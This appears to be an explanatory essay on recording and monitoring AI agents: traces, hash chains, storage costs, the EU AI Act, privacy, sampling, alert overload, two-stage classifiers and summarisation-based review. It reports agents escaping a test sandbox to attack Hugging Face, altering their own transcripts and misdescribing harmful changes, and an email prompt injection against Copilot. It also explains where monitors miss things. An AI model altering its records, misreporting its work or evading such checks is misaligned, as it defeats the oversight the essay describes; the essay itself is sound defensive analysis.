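
All seven spans share a trace identifier for the whole task, and the parent column links them into a tree. Someone who finds the payment in B3 can follow the parents back through B1 and A4 to the instruction in A1, even if the two agents run on different machines.

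The trace identifier has to travel with the request for this to work. W3C's *Trace Context*, a specification from the main standards body for the web, defines a line of text for the purpose and gives this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The longest block identifies the trace, and the next one identifies the span that made the request, here A4. The purchasing agent's software copies the trace identifier into all its own spans and records A4 as the parent of B1. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has a place for this line in its messages. Cole has proposed adding one to the Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to the programs people use to direct them.

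If the line gets lost, the purchasing agent starts a new trace, and the company ends up with two traces that each look complete. According to Langfuse, which makes tracing software, this happens by default when a program calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol. Sometimes the split is deliberate, for instance when different teams run the two programs.

Some work starts long after the request that caused it, such as checking a delivery three days later. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software, addresses these cases in *Traces*. It describes span links, which connect a span in one trace to a span in another.

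The outcome column shows only whether an operation finished without an error, which is what a span's default status means in OpenTelemetry's format. Selling a cube below cost therefore gets the same status as selling it at a profit. The trace does make that mistake easier to find, because it records the purchase price a few steps away from the order.

### Shared formats

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) call for a shared format for recording at least which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They note that the share of tools that let agents act directly, for example by editing files or moving money, rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026.

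OpenTelemetry has made the most detailed public attempt at such a format. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to fields such as the agent's identifier and version, the model, and the number of tokens, but few of these fields are required. For a tool call, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the operation type and, if the call failed, the error type, but only recommends recording the tool's name.

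Recording the contents is optional too. Unless an operator turns it on, the record omits the agent's instructions, the messages, the model's answers, and each tool's inputs and outputs. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that this material is often large and may be sensitive. With the default settings, the vending-machine trace would include nearly every step, but it would show only that a payment tool ran for 1.1 seconds, not that it paid $400 or to whom.

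Operators can instead store the contents separately, with stricter access, and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for systems in regular use where the volume is large or the data is sensitive, but its page still lists a common format for the references as a to-do item.

The conventions as a whole are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development" and, in a notice at *Generative AI semantic conventions*, directs readers to a separate repository. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) reports that the conventions moved there in June and that he found no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry has told makers of existing tools to keep producing their older format by default, so that updates don't break anything. A company that combines records from several tools may have to translate between versions.

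While OpenTelemetry defines field names, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out what a logging system for AI should be able to do. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft meant for use alongside a risk management system. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute, already refers to a 2026 edition and to a final draft of the European version. VDE, a German engineering association, describes a related European draft, EN 18229-1, intended to show companies how to comply with EU law. Under the draft, companies would decide which events to log based on the risks of the particular system. This approach suits a standard that covers everything from hiring software to medical devices, but two companies could follow the standard and keep quite different records.

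### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

A trace helps the people who hold it. Chan and colleagues look at what everyone else could see, and propose three measures.

| Measure | What it shows | Who could see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That an agent, or which agent, is behind a request | The other party, the service used, possibly regulators and other agents | Users may remove or fake it |
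| Real-time monitoring | Suspicious acts while they happen | The operator or the service used | Misses anything it can't recognise at once |
| Activity log | Inputs and outputs, for later study | The operator, with the service seeing its own part | Costs money and exposes users |

An identifier can be as simple as an extra line in a request to a website. It can also point to an "agent card" with details such as who runs the agent, what it may do, which tools it has and how it performed in safety tests. If several people report that an agent tried to defraud them, a regulator could look up the card and ask the operator to shut the agent down. A bank could refuse requests from agents that don't meet its security standards. A plain line of text is easy to copy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers may need cryptographic proof that they are genuine.

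If the agents' requests had carried identifiers, Hugging Face might have found out within hours whose agents were attacking it. But the agents reached the internet through a software store that wasn't supposed to give them access, so an identifier that OpenAI added at the normal exit from its network might have been missing from those requests. Agents that people run on their own hardware are even harder to cover, because there is no operator to attach an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for very large deployments, which use a noticeable amount of computing power.

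Monitoring and logging are easy to confuse because both involve software that reads an agent's inputs and outputs, but a monitor can discard each message after checking it. Discarding messages reassures business customers, and in 2024 some cloud providers promised not to keep logs, provided they could monitor for abuse. Monitoring without logs works for clear rules, such as a spending limit, but it doesn't help with a problem that nobody knew to look for, because no records remain to search later.

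Monitors can also combine information from several agents. For example, Chan and colleagues note that pricing agents whose prices move together may be colluding. When an agent tries something unusually consequential, such as a very large purchase or starting many sub-agents, a monitor could pause it until the user confirms, much as banks suspend a card after a suspicious payment.

### Using an agent's memory as a record

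Many agents need to remember what they have done to do their work, and that memory could also serve as a record of their actions. DeChant (2025) examines this idea in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*. Episodic memory is memory of particular events that someone took part in, such as a trip to Paris, as opposed to knowing that Paris is the capital of France.

An agent with such a memory could answer questions that are hard to answer from a log, such as whether it has done something like this before or what was different this time. It could also produce summaries that mention only potentially dangerous acts. DeChant thinks this could be more useful and accessible than simple logging, and that people will have to rely on it when agents work where nobody can watch them.

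DeChant also sees several dangers. To keep up a complicated lie, an agent has to remember both what it did and what it told people. As evidence that memory could help agents deceive, he cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it could write down its reasoning. This evidence is weak because notes made while thinking about one task are quite different from a memory of past tasks. An agent might also learn when safety audits usually take place, or draw the wrong lesson from an event. For example, a household robot that sees its owner fetch sugar from a neighbour's flat might later walk in without asking.

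DeChant proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. They should be stored so that users can separate them from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit them.

The fourth principle is needed because an agent rewarded for what it reports could improve its report more easily than its work. DeChant admits some tension between this principle and the second. The second also creates a separate problem for oversight, because it would let a user who has misused an agent delete the evidence. Memories also have to be compressed to be practical, so they may leave out whatever the agent considered unimportant. An agent's memory therefore seems better suited to helping people find the right part of a log than to replacing the log.

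### Clocks and gaps

Computers' clocks drift apart unless something keeps correcting them. Suppose the purchasing agent's clock in the earlier example is 200 milliseconds slow. B1 then appears to start at 10:00:08.8, a tenth of a second before the request that caused it.

The parent column still gives the right order for those two spans, since a request has to come before its response. But if both agents change the same file at about the same time and neither has called the other, only the clocks can show which change came first. US rules for recording share trades let brokers' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. A typical race between traders in London lasts 5 to 10 microseconds, so a clock within the US limit could be off by thousands of times the length of the race.

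Recorded times can also be wrong. OpenTelemetry's introductory page has a sample trace in which one span ends four hours after its parent, although everything else in the trace happens within a millisecond. Someone almost certainly typed 22 instead of 18 for the hour. A program that searched this trace for slow operations would report that the span lasted four hours.

Missing records are harder to spot than wrong timestamps. Automatic recording may not cover tools that a company wrote itself, so OpenTelemetry asks developers to add the missing recording calls by hand. If an agent runs a script in a shell and the script opens a hundred files and contacts a dozen servers, the trace may still contain only one tool call. The operator needs records from the operating system and the network to see the rest. Some operators save money by logging only actions above a certain level of importance or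 by keeping only a sample of traces. Both are reasonable, but they require a guess about what will matter.

### Records that agents can alter

Agents altered at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave its outside investigators. The usual protection against such changes is append-only storage, which lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. The storage should run on a machine the agent can't control, because an agent with administrator rights could otherwise turn the protection off.

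A hash chain makes it possible to check whether anyone has changed an entry anyway. A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, and a tiny change in the data gives a completely different number. In a hash chain, each entry gets a seal that also depends on the seal before it:

h_t = H(h_(t−1), e_t)

Here e_t is entry number t, h_t is its seal and H is the hash function. In a toy version, the first seal is the first payment. Each later seal is the remainder after multiplying the previous seal by 7, adding the new payment and dividing by 97.

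| Entry | Payment | Seal | Seal if the second payment becomes $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | $35 | 78 | 73 |
| 3 | $15 | 76 | 41 |

Anyone who wrote down the final seal, 76, can tell that something has changed, even without a copy of the entries. With the toy function, someone could easily hide a change by raising a payment by exactly $97, which leaves the seal the same. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry that gives the same seal.

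If the only copy of the seals is in the log, an agent that controls the log could change an entry and recalculate every seal after it without being detected. The operator therefore has to send the latest seal regularly to somewhere the agent can't reach, ideally to another organisation. If the operator does this every minute, the agent can still rewrite or delete entries undetected, but only those added since the last seal was sent.

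Even a perfect hash chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since they were added. One of OpenAI's agents described a harmful change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and a hash chain would have preserved that description. The chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged or restore an entry that someone has destroyed. An alteration goes unnoticed unless somebody compares the hashes.

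Getting records from more than one source is a better way to deal with false entries. An agent may be able to change its own transcript, but the payment service will have its own entry for the $400.

### What storage costs

Srikumar and Nguyen imagine a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, the cost of storing and processing the data would become impractical. Whether that is true depends largely on how the bank records model calls.

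An agent run of 1,000 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens of text, produces a transcript of one million tokens, or 4 megabytes at about four bytes a token. If 1,000 agents each complete one such run a day, they produce 4 gigabytes of transcripts a day and about 730 gigabytes in six months. Storing those six months of transcripts costs about $17 a month at 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, Amazon's usual list price for standard cloud storage in the United States.

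But a model normally has to receive the whole history again at every step. If the operator logs the full input of every call, as OpenTelemetry's field for input messages allows, the first step stores 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and the last a million. The total for one run is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) ≈ 500 million tokens

or 500 times the transcript. Six months of this would fill about 366 terabytes and cost about $8,400 a month. Storing only what is new at each step avoids nearly all of that, and compression would also help, since the text is so repetitive. Screenshots are harder to avoid. Half a megabyte of images per step would come to about $2,100 a month.

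These figures leave out the software that receives the data and makes it searchable, which can cost far more than the storage. At 50 cents per gigabyte, a logging service would charge about $60 a month for the transcripts alone and $30,000 with the full histories. Srikumar and Nguyen's warning is therefore plausible for an operator that logs everything in the most wasteful way, but plain transcripts are cheap to keep. Reading them is much more expensive. The outside investigation at OpenAI used about $300 worth of AI models per transcript. At that rate, examining one day's output from these 1,000 agents would cost $300,000, although the investigation searched longer transcripts and did so twelve times.

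### An audit trail for a whole market

The Consolidated Audit Trail, which US regulators ordered after the crash of May 2010, shows what near-complete recording requires. Exchanges and brokers must report every order for US-listed shares and options, along with every change, cancellation and trade. Identifiers link these reports so that regulators can follow an order from one firm to the next, as in a trace. Brokers did not begin reporting until 2020.

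The system's budget for 2025 was close to $250 million, several times what the SEC had expected when it approved the plan in 2016. That is about $1 million per trading day. The audit trail takes in hundreds of billions of records on a typical day, and at a round 500 billion, a million records cost about $2. The 1,000 agents in the storage example take a million steps a day, so recording them at that rate would cost about $2 a day. The rate would be hard to match, though, because orders are short, have fixed fields and come in enormous numbers, and because the budget doesn't include what brokers spend preparing their reports.

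Despite its cost, the audit trail doesn't include futures, where the 2010 crash began. Regulators investigating a similar crash today would have the later stock trades in one database but would still have to collect the earlier futures trades elsewhere.

In July 2025, a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the SEC's 2023 decision on who pays for the system. It found that the SEC hadn't justified letting the exchanges pass all of their costs on to brokers and had relied on an outdated cost estimate. The ruling didn't forbid collecting the data, which investors had challenged separately in a Texas court in 2024, arguing that recording everyone's trades without a warrant is an unconstitutional search.

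### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes logging a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Three of its articles matter here:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs that it controls for at least six months.
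- Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It also requires deployers to assign people to oversee the system.

Six months is the minimum, but the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws can change it, especially those on data protection. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

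Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's hacking tests in any case, since the Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market.

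Keeping logs for six months would be enough for many fast incidents but not for some slow ones. In the German petrol study, margins took about a year to rise clearly. An investigator who became suspicious at that point could find that the logs from the first six months were gone. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to outlast the agent, since its effects can come later and a user may start a new agent with the old one's memory. In that case, investigators may need to join the two agents' logs.

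### Privacy

Keeping logs for longer also means keeping information about people for longer. If an agent handles someone's email, shopping and medical appointments, a complete log of its activity is close to a full record of that person's life. It also contains messages from friends and colleagues who never agreed to deal with an agent. Chan and colleagues warn that operators or governments could abuse such logs for surveillance, and that agents may be easier to monitor than people because so much of their activity passes through a few companies.

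Their first answer is to collect less where the risk is lower. They also suggest limiting how much detail people can see and how many records they can get. A researcher may need only totals, to which the operator can add random noise so that they reveal almost nothing about any individual. An investigator may need single records, but only some investigators will need the names in them. An outsider could get all the records, only those matching an approved search, or only specific ones after giving a good reason. Users could also hand decisions about access to a trust that represents them.

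Records of share trading are an example of the middle level of detail. In February 2025, the SEC excused brokers from reporting customers' names, addresses and birth years to the audit trail. Each customer still has a code, so regulators can follow one person's trades across brokers and ask a broker for the name if they need it. This reduces the damage if someone steals the database, but it slows investigations.

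Deleting logs early protects privacy more thoroughly but makes oversight harder. Chan and colleagues mention that Google's "no-logging" option in 2024 kept logs for 72 hours. OpenAI's agents first extracted data from Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Under a 72-hour limit, the records of that first theft would have disappeared on 14 July, six days before OpenAI made the connection.

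Hash chains also make deletion awkward, because removing an entry breaks the chain. An operator can instead keep the contents in a separate store and chain only their hashes, each computed with a random number mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents by trial and error. It can then delete a customer's messages and leave the chain intact. The operator could also keep the bare trace for years and the contents for a few months. A bare trace can still be revealing. It could show, for example, that an agent contacted a cancer clinic every week, even if it didn't include the messages.

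## Deciding how much to check

An operator can cheaply keep every transcript but can't afford to have people read them all, so it has to decide how many to check and how to choose them.

### Checking a random sample

The simplest method is to choose runs at random. If a reviewer checks a share p of all runs, each harmful run has a chance of 1 − p of going unchecked. When k runs are harmful, all of them go unchecked with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

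1 − (1 − p)^k

A reviewer who checks a random 1 percent of runs has about a 7 percent chance of catching at least one harmful run if there are seven, and about a 95 percent chance if there are 300. Random checks of this size therefore usually find common faults but miss rare ones. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the seven, the reviewer would need to check 35 percent of all runs.

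The sampling rate also affects how long it takes to detect a fault. At 1 percent, a reviewer catches one harmful run in every hundred on average. If a fault causes 300 harmful runs a day, the reviewer first catches one after about eight hours, but if it causes seven a day, detection takes about two weeks. Many harmful runs can go undetected even when the sample contains none. A company that checks 1,000 of its 100,000 runs and finds nothing wrong can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 300 were harmful.

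A big advantage of random checks is that nobody needs to know in advance what kind of run is likely to be harmful. An agent also can't predict which runs will be checked, so it can't behave well only in those.

Computer network operators have long relied on sampling. Srikumar and Nguyen mention NetFlow, a protocol for reporting on network traffic, which lets an operator log one packet in 1,000 (a packet is a small unit of data sent as one piece). At that rate, a transfer of a million packets leaves about 1,000 entries, enough to estimate its size to within a few percent, but a break-in that takes 20 packets has a 2 percent chance of leaving any entry at all.

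Tracing systems often keep only a sample too, but they normally keep or discard whole traces. If the vending-machine company kept each span independently with a probability of one in ten, it would keep all seven spans of its reorder only once in ten million times. Some systems decide whether to keep a trace when the task starts, which takes little computation but ignores what happens later. Others wait until the task ends, so that they can keep every trace with an error or an unusual delay. Even these could discard the trace of a sale below cost, since it ends without an error.

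It is therefore safer to keep everything and sample only what people read, since the other transcripts then remain available for a later search.

### Why most alerts are false

An operator can have a monitor check every act instead of having people read a few runs, but the number of false alarms then becomes a problem. Suppose a company's agents perform a million acts a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90 percent of harmful acts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It flags nine harmful acts and about 1,000 harmless ones each day. Fewer than 1 percent of the 1,009 alerts are real, and reviewing them all at five minutes each takes about 84 hours.

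Doing this every day would take about 15 people working 40 hours a week. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that a fully staffed security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks, most commonly has between two and ten people. Five minutes is also only enough time to read about 1,200 words of a transcript that may run to hundreds of thousands.

The same problem came up decades ago in intrusion detection, which uses software to look for break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for such a system. In the example, raising recall to 100 percent would add one real alert a day, while halving the false-positive rate would save 42 hours of review. The next table shows the effect of changing this rate while recall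 stays at 90 percent.

| False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,009 | 0.09% | 834 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 84 |
| 0.01% | 109 | 8% | 9 |
| 0.001% | 19 | 47% | 1.6 |

In practice, reducing false alarms would also reduce recall. The easiest way to do it is to make the monitor flag only the acts it scores as most suspicious, and it then misses more harmful ones. But a longer list of alerts is also a problem, because reviewers miss rare targets. If they missed 30 percent, as people did in the visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, they would recognise about six of the nine real alerts.

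Grouping the alerts by run may not help much. If the million acts come from 1,000 runs of 1,000 acts each, and false alarms occur independently, about 630 of the runs contain at least one false alarm. In practice, though, false alarms tend to cluster. The same harmless command may set off the monitor hundreds of times, and an engineer who fixes the rule that flags it removes all those alerts at once.

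### Alert overload in security teams

Security teams have worked with such monitors for years, and their main complaint is still false alarms. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that 73 percent of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64 percent a year earlier. The volume of data came second, at 60 percent, and a shortage of skilled staff third, at 59 percent. The share who said they encountered false positives "very frequently", the highest of five options, rose from 13 to 20 percent.

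The survey had only about 300 respondents, and its sponsor, Rapid7, sells security software. It recorded what people said about their work and did not measure how many attacks they missed. Many of the answers are probably impressions, since only 43 percent of respondents said that their organisation tracks its false-positive rate. Still, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of 444 security staff in which practitioners again complained of too many alerts that nobody had connected to each other, and of too little context to judge them.

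Much of the overload comes from having more alerts than analysts have time to check. The SANS Institute calculates in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts, working without breaks, to spend ten minutes on each alert. Teams with a tenth of that staff have to close most alerts after a glance or leave them unopened. Unopened alerts are also "recorded but not read", though a monitor has already flagged them.

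Organisations could avoid some of this work by letting software respond to alerts automatically. However, Lemon found that the share of organisations that fully automate their responses fell from 16 to 13 percent, and suggests that caution about false positives is a likely reason. An automatic response to a false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

### Checking in two stages

A monitor that makes few mistakes is usually expensive to run. To save money, an operator can run a cheap test on everything and a costly one only on what the cheap test flags. The average cost per act is

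c1 + f × c2

where c1 is the cost of the cheap test, c2 is the cost of the costly one, and f is the share of acts that the cheap test flags.

In this hypothetical case, the cheap test costs 0.02 cents per act and the costly test costs 1 cent. The cheap test catches 98 percent of harmful acts and flags 5 percent of harmless ones. The costly test runs only on the flagged acts, catching 92 percent of the harmful ones and flagging 2 percent of the harmless ones. Together they have a recall of about 90 percent (98 percent × 92 percent) and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent (5 percent × 2 percent), which matches the monitor in the earlier example. Checking a million acts a day this way costs about $700, compared with $10,000 for running the costly test on all of them.

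People still have to review the same 1,009 alerts. At $60 an hour, that costs about $5,000 a day, seven times as much as the two tests combined. A two-stage check reduces review time only if the operator spends some of the money it saves on a more accurate second test.

Multiplying the two recalls is correct if the tests' errors are independent, meaning that when one test misses a harmful act, the other is no more or less likely than usual to miss it too. If each test alone would catch 90 percent of harmful acts, the combined recall is 81 percent when their errors are independent, 90 percent when they miss exactly the same acts, and 80 percent when they miss entirely different ones. Shared blind spots raise the combined recall because an act reaches a reviewer only if both tests flag it. But the tests may also tend to flag the same harmless acts, and then more of those acts reach the reviewer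 than multiplying the false alarm rates suggests.

The second test only checks what the first test flags, so the two together can't have higher recall than the first test alone. The first test should therefore have a low threshold for flagging.

### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a check of this kind. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models that check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and block the answer if they find any. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original system added 23 percent to computing costs, and compares four designs, including its own version of the original.

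| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original: questions and answers checked separately | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, the first a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the third design, the first-stage model costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on roughly 10 percent of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per conversation, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage makes up 77 percent of that total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report, so making the second stage cheaper would have saved little.

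The final design therefore replaces the first-stage model with a linear probe. While Claude writes an answer, it computes numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to score how harmful the conversation looks. Because Claude computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with almost equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and this classifier agreed less closely in their rankings than two separate classifiers did. That is useful when a system averages scores, because one can correct the other's errors.

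The team ran this design on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without letting it block anything. The probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1 percent for traffic to a different model, Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the table, since 3.5 percent of 23 percent is 0.8 percent. The same check adds a smaller percentage to the computation needed to run a larger model.

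Checking in stages produced only part of the saving. Costs fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third designs, but the newer second-stage classifier alone would have cut them by a factor of three. The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent reported for the original system, but the team's own version of that system had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent.

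The lower cost doesn't seem to have made the system easier to defeat. People paid to break it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the original. One weakness is too few to compare the rates precisely.

Monitoring agents would be harder. The classifiers look for one subject in a conversation, while an agent can do harm through steps that each look ordinary. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a bank that rents a model from an AI company couldn't add a probe itself. The classifiers also refuse requests automatically, including some harmless ones, so nobody has to review each decision. A monitor that instead flagged 0.05 percent of a million daily acts for a person to examine would create 500 alerts and 42 hours of work a day.

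### Checking risky agents more often

Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that companies divide agents into tiers by risk, choose how much detail to log for each agent, and then concentrate monitoring where a failure would do the most damage. They argue that companies currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. Under their proposal, an agent that checks whether loan applications comply with the law would be monitored far more closely than one that summarises meeting notes.

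Srikumar and a larger group of authors had earlier set out three factors for such decisions, in Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*:

- Stakes: how serious a failure would be. Handling financial data counts as high-stakes, and scheduling or summarising as low-stakes.
- Reversibility: whether someone can undo the action. A payment or a sent message counts as irreversible.
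- Affordances: what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that picks its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions needs more monitoring than one with a fixed set of tools.

Sorting runs into risk tiers can make a limited number of checks much more effective. Suppose a company has 100,000 runs and can check 1,000 of them. It puts 2,000 runs in a high-risk tier and checks 800 of those, then uses the remaining 200 checks on the other 98,000 runs. The table compares this plan with checking 1 percent of all runs.

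| Harmful runs | Chance of catching at least one, 1% of everything | Chance with tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 7, all in the high-risk tier | 7% | 97% |
| 7, all in the low-risk tier | 7% | 1% |
| 300, all in the low-risk tier | 95% | 46% |

The last two rows show the main objection to the proposal, that harm may begin in a tier the company judged to be safe. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves mention a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker send an email instructing the agent to pass on a user's sensitive files, without the user clicking on anything. Someone who thought of the assistant as a tool for summarising documents would have put it in a low tier, but the Partnership on AI's list puts access to sensitive data in a high one. So it is safer to assign tiers by what an agent can access than by what its users ask it to do, and to reassign them whenever that access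 changes.

The Partnership on AI lists agents in a sandbox or test environment as examples of reversible action, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking a test in a sandbox. OpenAI had in effect set up its own tiers by focusing its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work, but the activity began in research runs. A careful ranking might still have put the test, ExploitGym, near the top because its agents were practising break-ins.

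Srikumar and Nguyen argue, against people who would rather restrict agents than monitor them, that restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted. Tiers have a similar weakness, because a company has to predict where failures will happen. A two-stage check depends less on such predictions, because its first test uses few enough resources to examine every act, including those of supposedly safe agents. A company could run that test everywhere, use the tiers to decide how readily to pass an act on to the more demanding second test, and keep a random sample from every tier to find out whether its ranking is right.

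### How much AI companies check

AI companies themselves use agents for research and to train new models. Monitors read the transcripts after the agents have acted, and people examine what the monitors flag. The research group GovAI calls this offline monitoring. The share of activity that people see so depends mostly on how much the monitors flag. In the earlier example, monitors check all one million acts and people check about one in a thousand.

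Outsiders know little about what share of AI output companies actually monitor. As far as GovAI is aware, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published information about their offline monitoring. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that they have published too little for others to judge how well the monitoring works. GovAI asks companies to report what fraction of their models' output they monitor, separately for each type of use. Without that breakdown, a company could report a high overall figure while monitoring nearly all of its coding agents and hardly any of its research runs.

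Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written or altered to include harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard flagged transcripts, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the transcripts reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is not very informative if the employees noticed only obvious cases.

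A high success rate at one step can hide losses at others. Suppose a company monitors 95 percent of its agents' activity, and its monitors flag 90 percent of the harmful acts they read. Filters pass on 80 percent of those, and reviewers recognise 70 percent of what reaches them. The company catches only about 48 percent of harmful acts, even though it can truthfully report the monitors' 90 percent rate. GovAI therefore wants companies to report how many synthetic attacks reach human review and how many of those the reviewers escalate. It also wants them to report the time between an attack and its detection, since offline monitoring can't stop an act that has already happened.

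These tests are useful only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. A company that tested its monitors only on single agents stealing a password or deleting a file would learn little about whether those monitors could catch hundreds of agents coordinating through a message board, as OpenAI's agents did.

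## Using AI to read the records

AI models can read transcripts far faster than people can, so many oversight systems have a model read them first and show people only what it selects. But those people can't easily tell what the model overlooked or misunderstood, as METR's investigators found when they used AI analysts.

### Summarising the summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. A user who asks it to click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A monitor that scores each request separately can't tell the two apart. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the method that Anthropic developed for this problem. It has five steps:

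1. Split the records. Each piece is one interaction, meaning what the model received and what it produced. This can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots.
2. Summarise each piece. A model reduces it to a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.
3. Summarise the summaries. Hundreds of them fit into a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so a model can describe everything that one user did. It also cites typical interactions.
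4. Rank the results. The model assigns each user's activity to a tier of harm, using definitions and examples that Anthropic supplies.
5. Open the originals. A reviewer who agrees that a summary looks like a violation reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations and may have picked the few interactions that fit its description.

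The same steps work for one long agent run. Suppose an operator splits a transcript of one million tokens into 20 pieces and has a model summarise each piece in 300 tokens. A second pass shortens those 6,000 tokens to 600, or about 450 words. A person can read that in two minutes, while the full transcript would take 52 hours. A thousand such summaries would still take 32 hours to read, so the operator also needs the ranking.

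Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals. They judged 96 percent accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. Sumers and colleagues give no such figures for the second stage, which involves more interpretation, though they say reviewers found those summaries highly reliable.

The method can also catch harms that the instructions don't specifically mention. For example, Anthropic told the model to flag anything clearly harmful, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

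### Finding patterns across many users

Hierarchical summarisation usually examines one user closely. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across all users. A model first writes a short description of each conversation. Software then converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups conversations with similar embeddings. A model names the groups and arranges them under broader headings. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

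Clio groups conversations by meaning, so nobody has to decide in advance what to count. In one large group, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its other monitors, by looking for groups of conversations that the monitors and a separate model rated differently. The monitors had been wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

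When Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation, its models could review only one long interaction at a time. By 2026, leading models could take in more than 800,000 tokens, so a monitor can now read many complete runs without summarising them first. Newer tools let analysts ask their own questions about a set of transcripts, and some monitors judge a run while it is in progress.

### Searching transcripts by question

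Docent, a tool released in 2025, searches transcripts for behaviour instead of words. The analyst describes a behaviour, and a language model reads every transcript and flags those that match. The description has to be precise. "Did the agent use its tools badly?" could be interpreted in many ways, whereas "Did the agent repeat the same failed action at least twice without changing its approach?" has a fairly clear answer.

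Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested agents based on nine models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Their paper reports 21,730 runs, while Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, gives a total of 25,000. The team used Docent to read the logs of 2,184 runs, about 9 percent of Kirgis's total. These runs came from four of the benchmarks, so they aren't a random sample of the whole.

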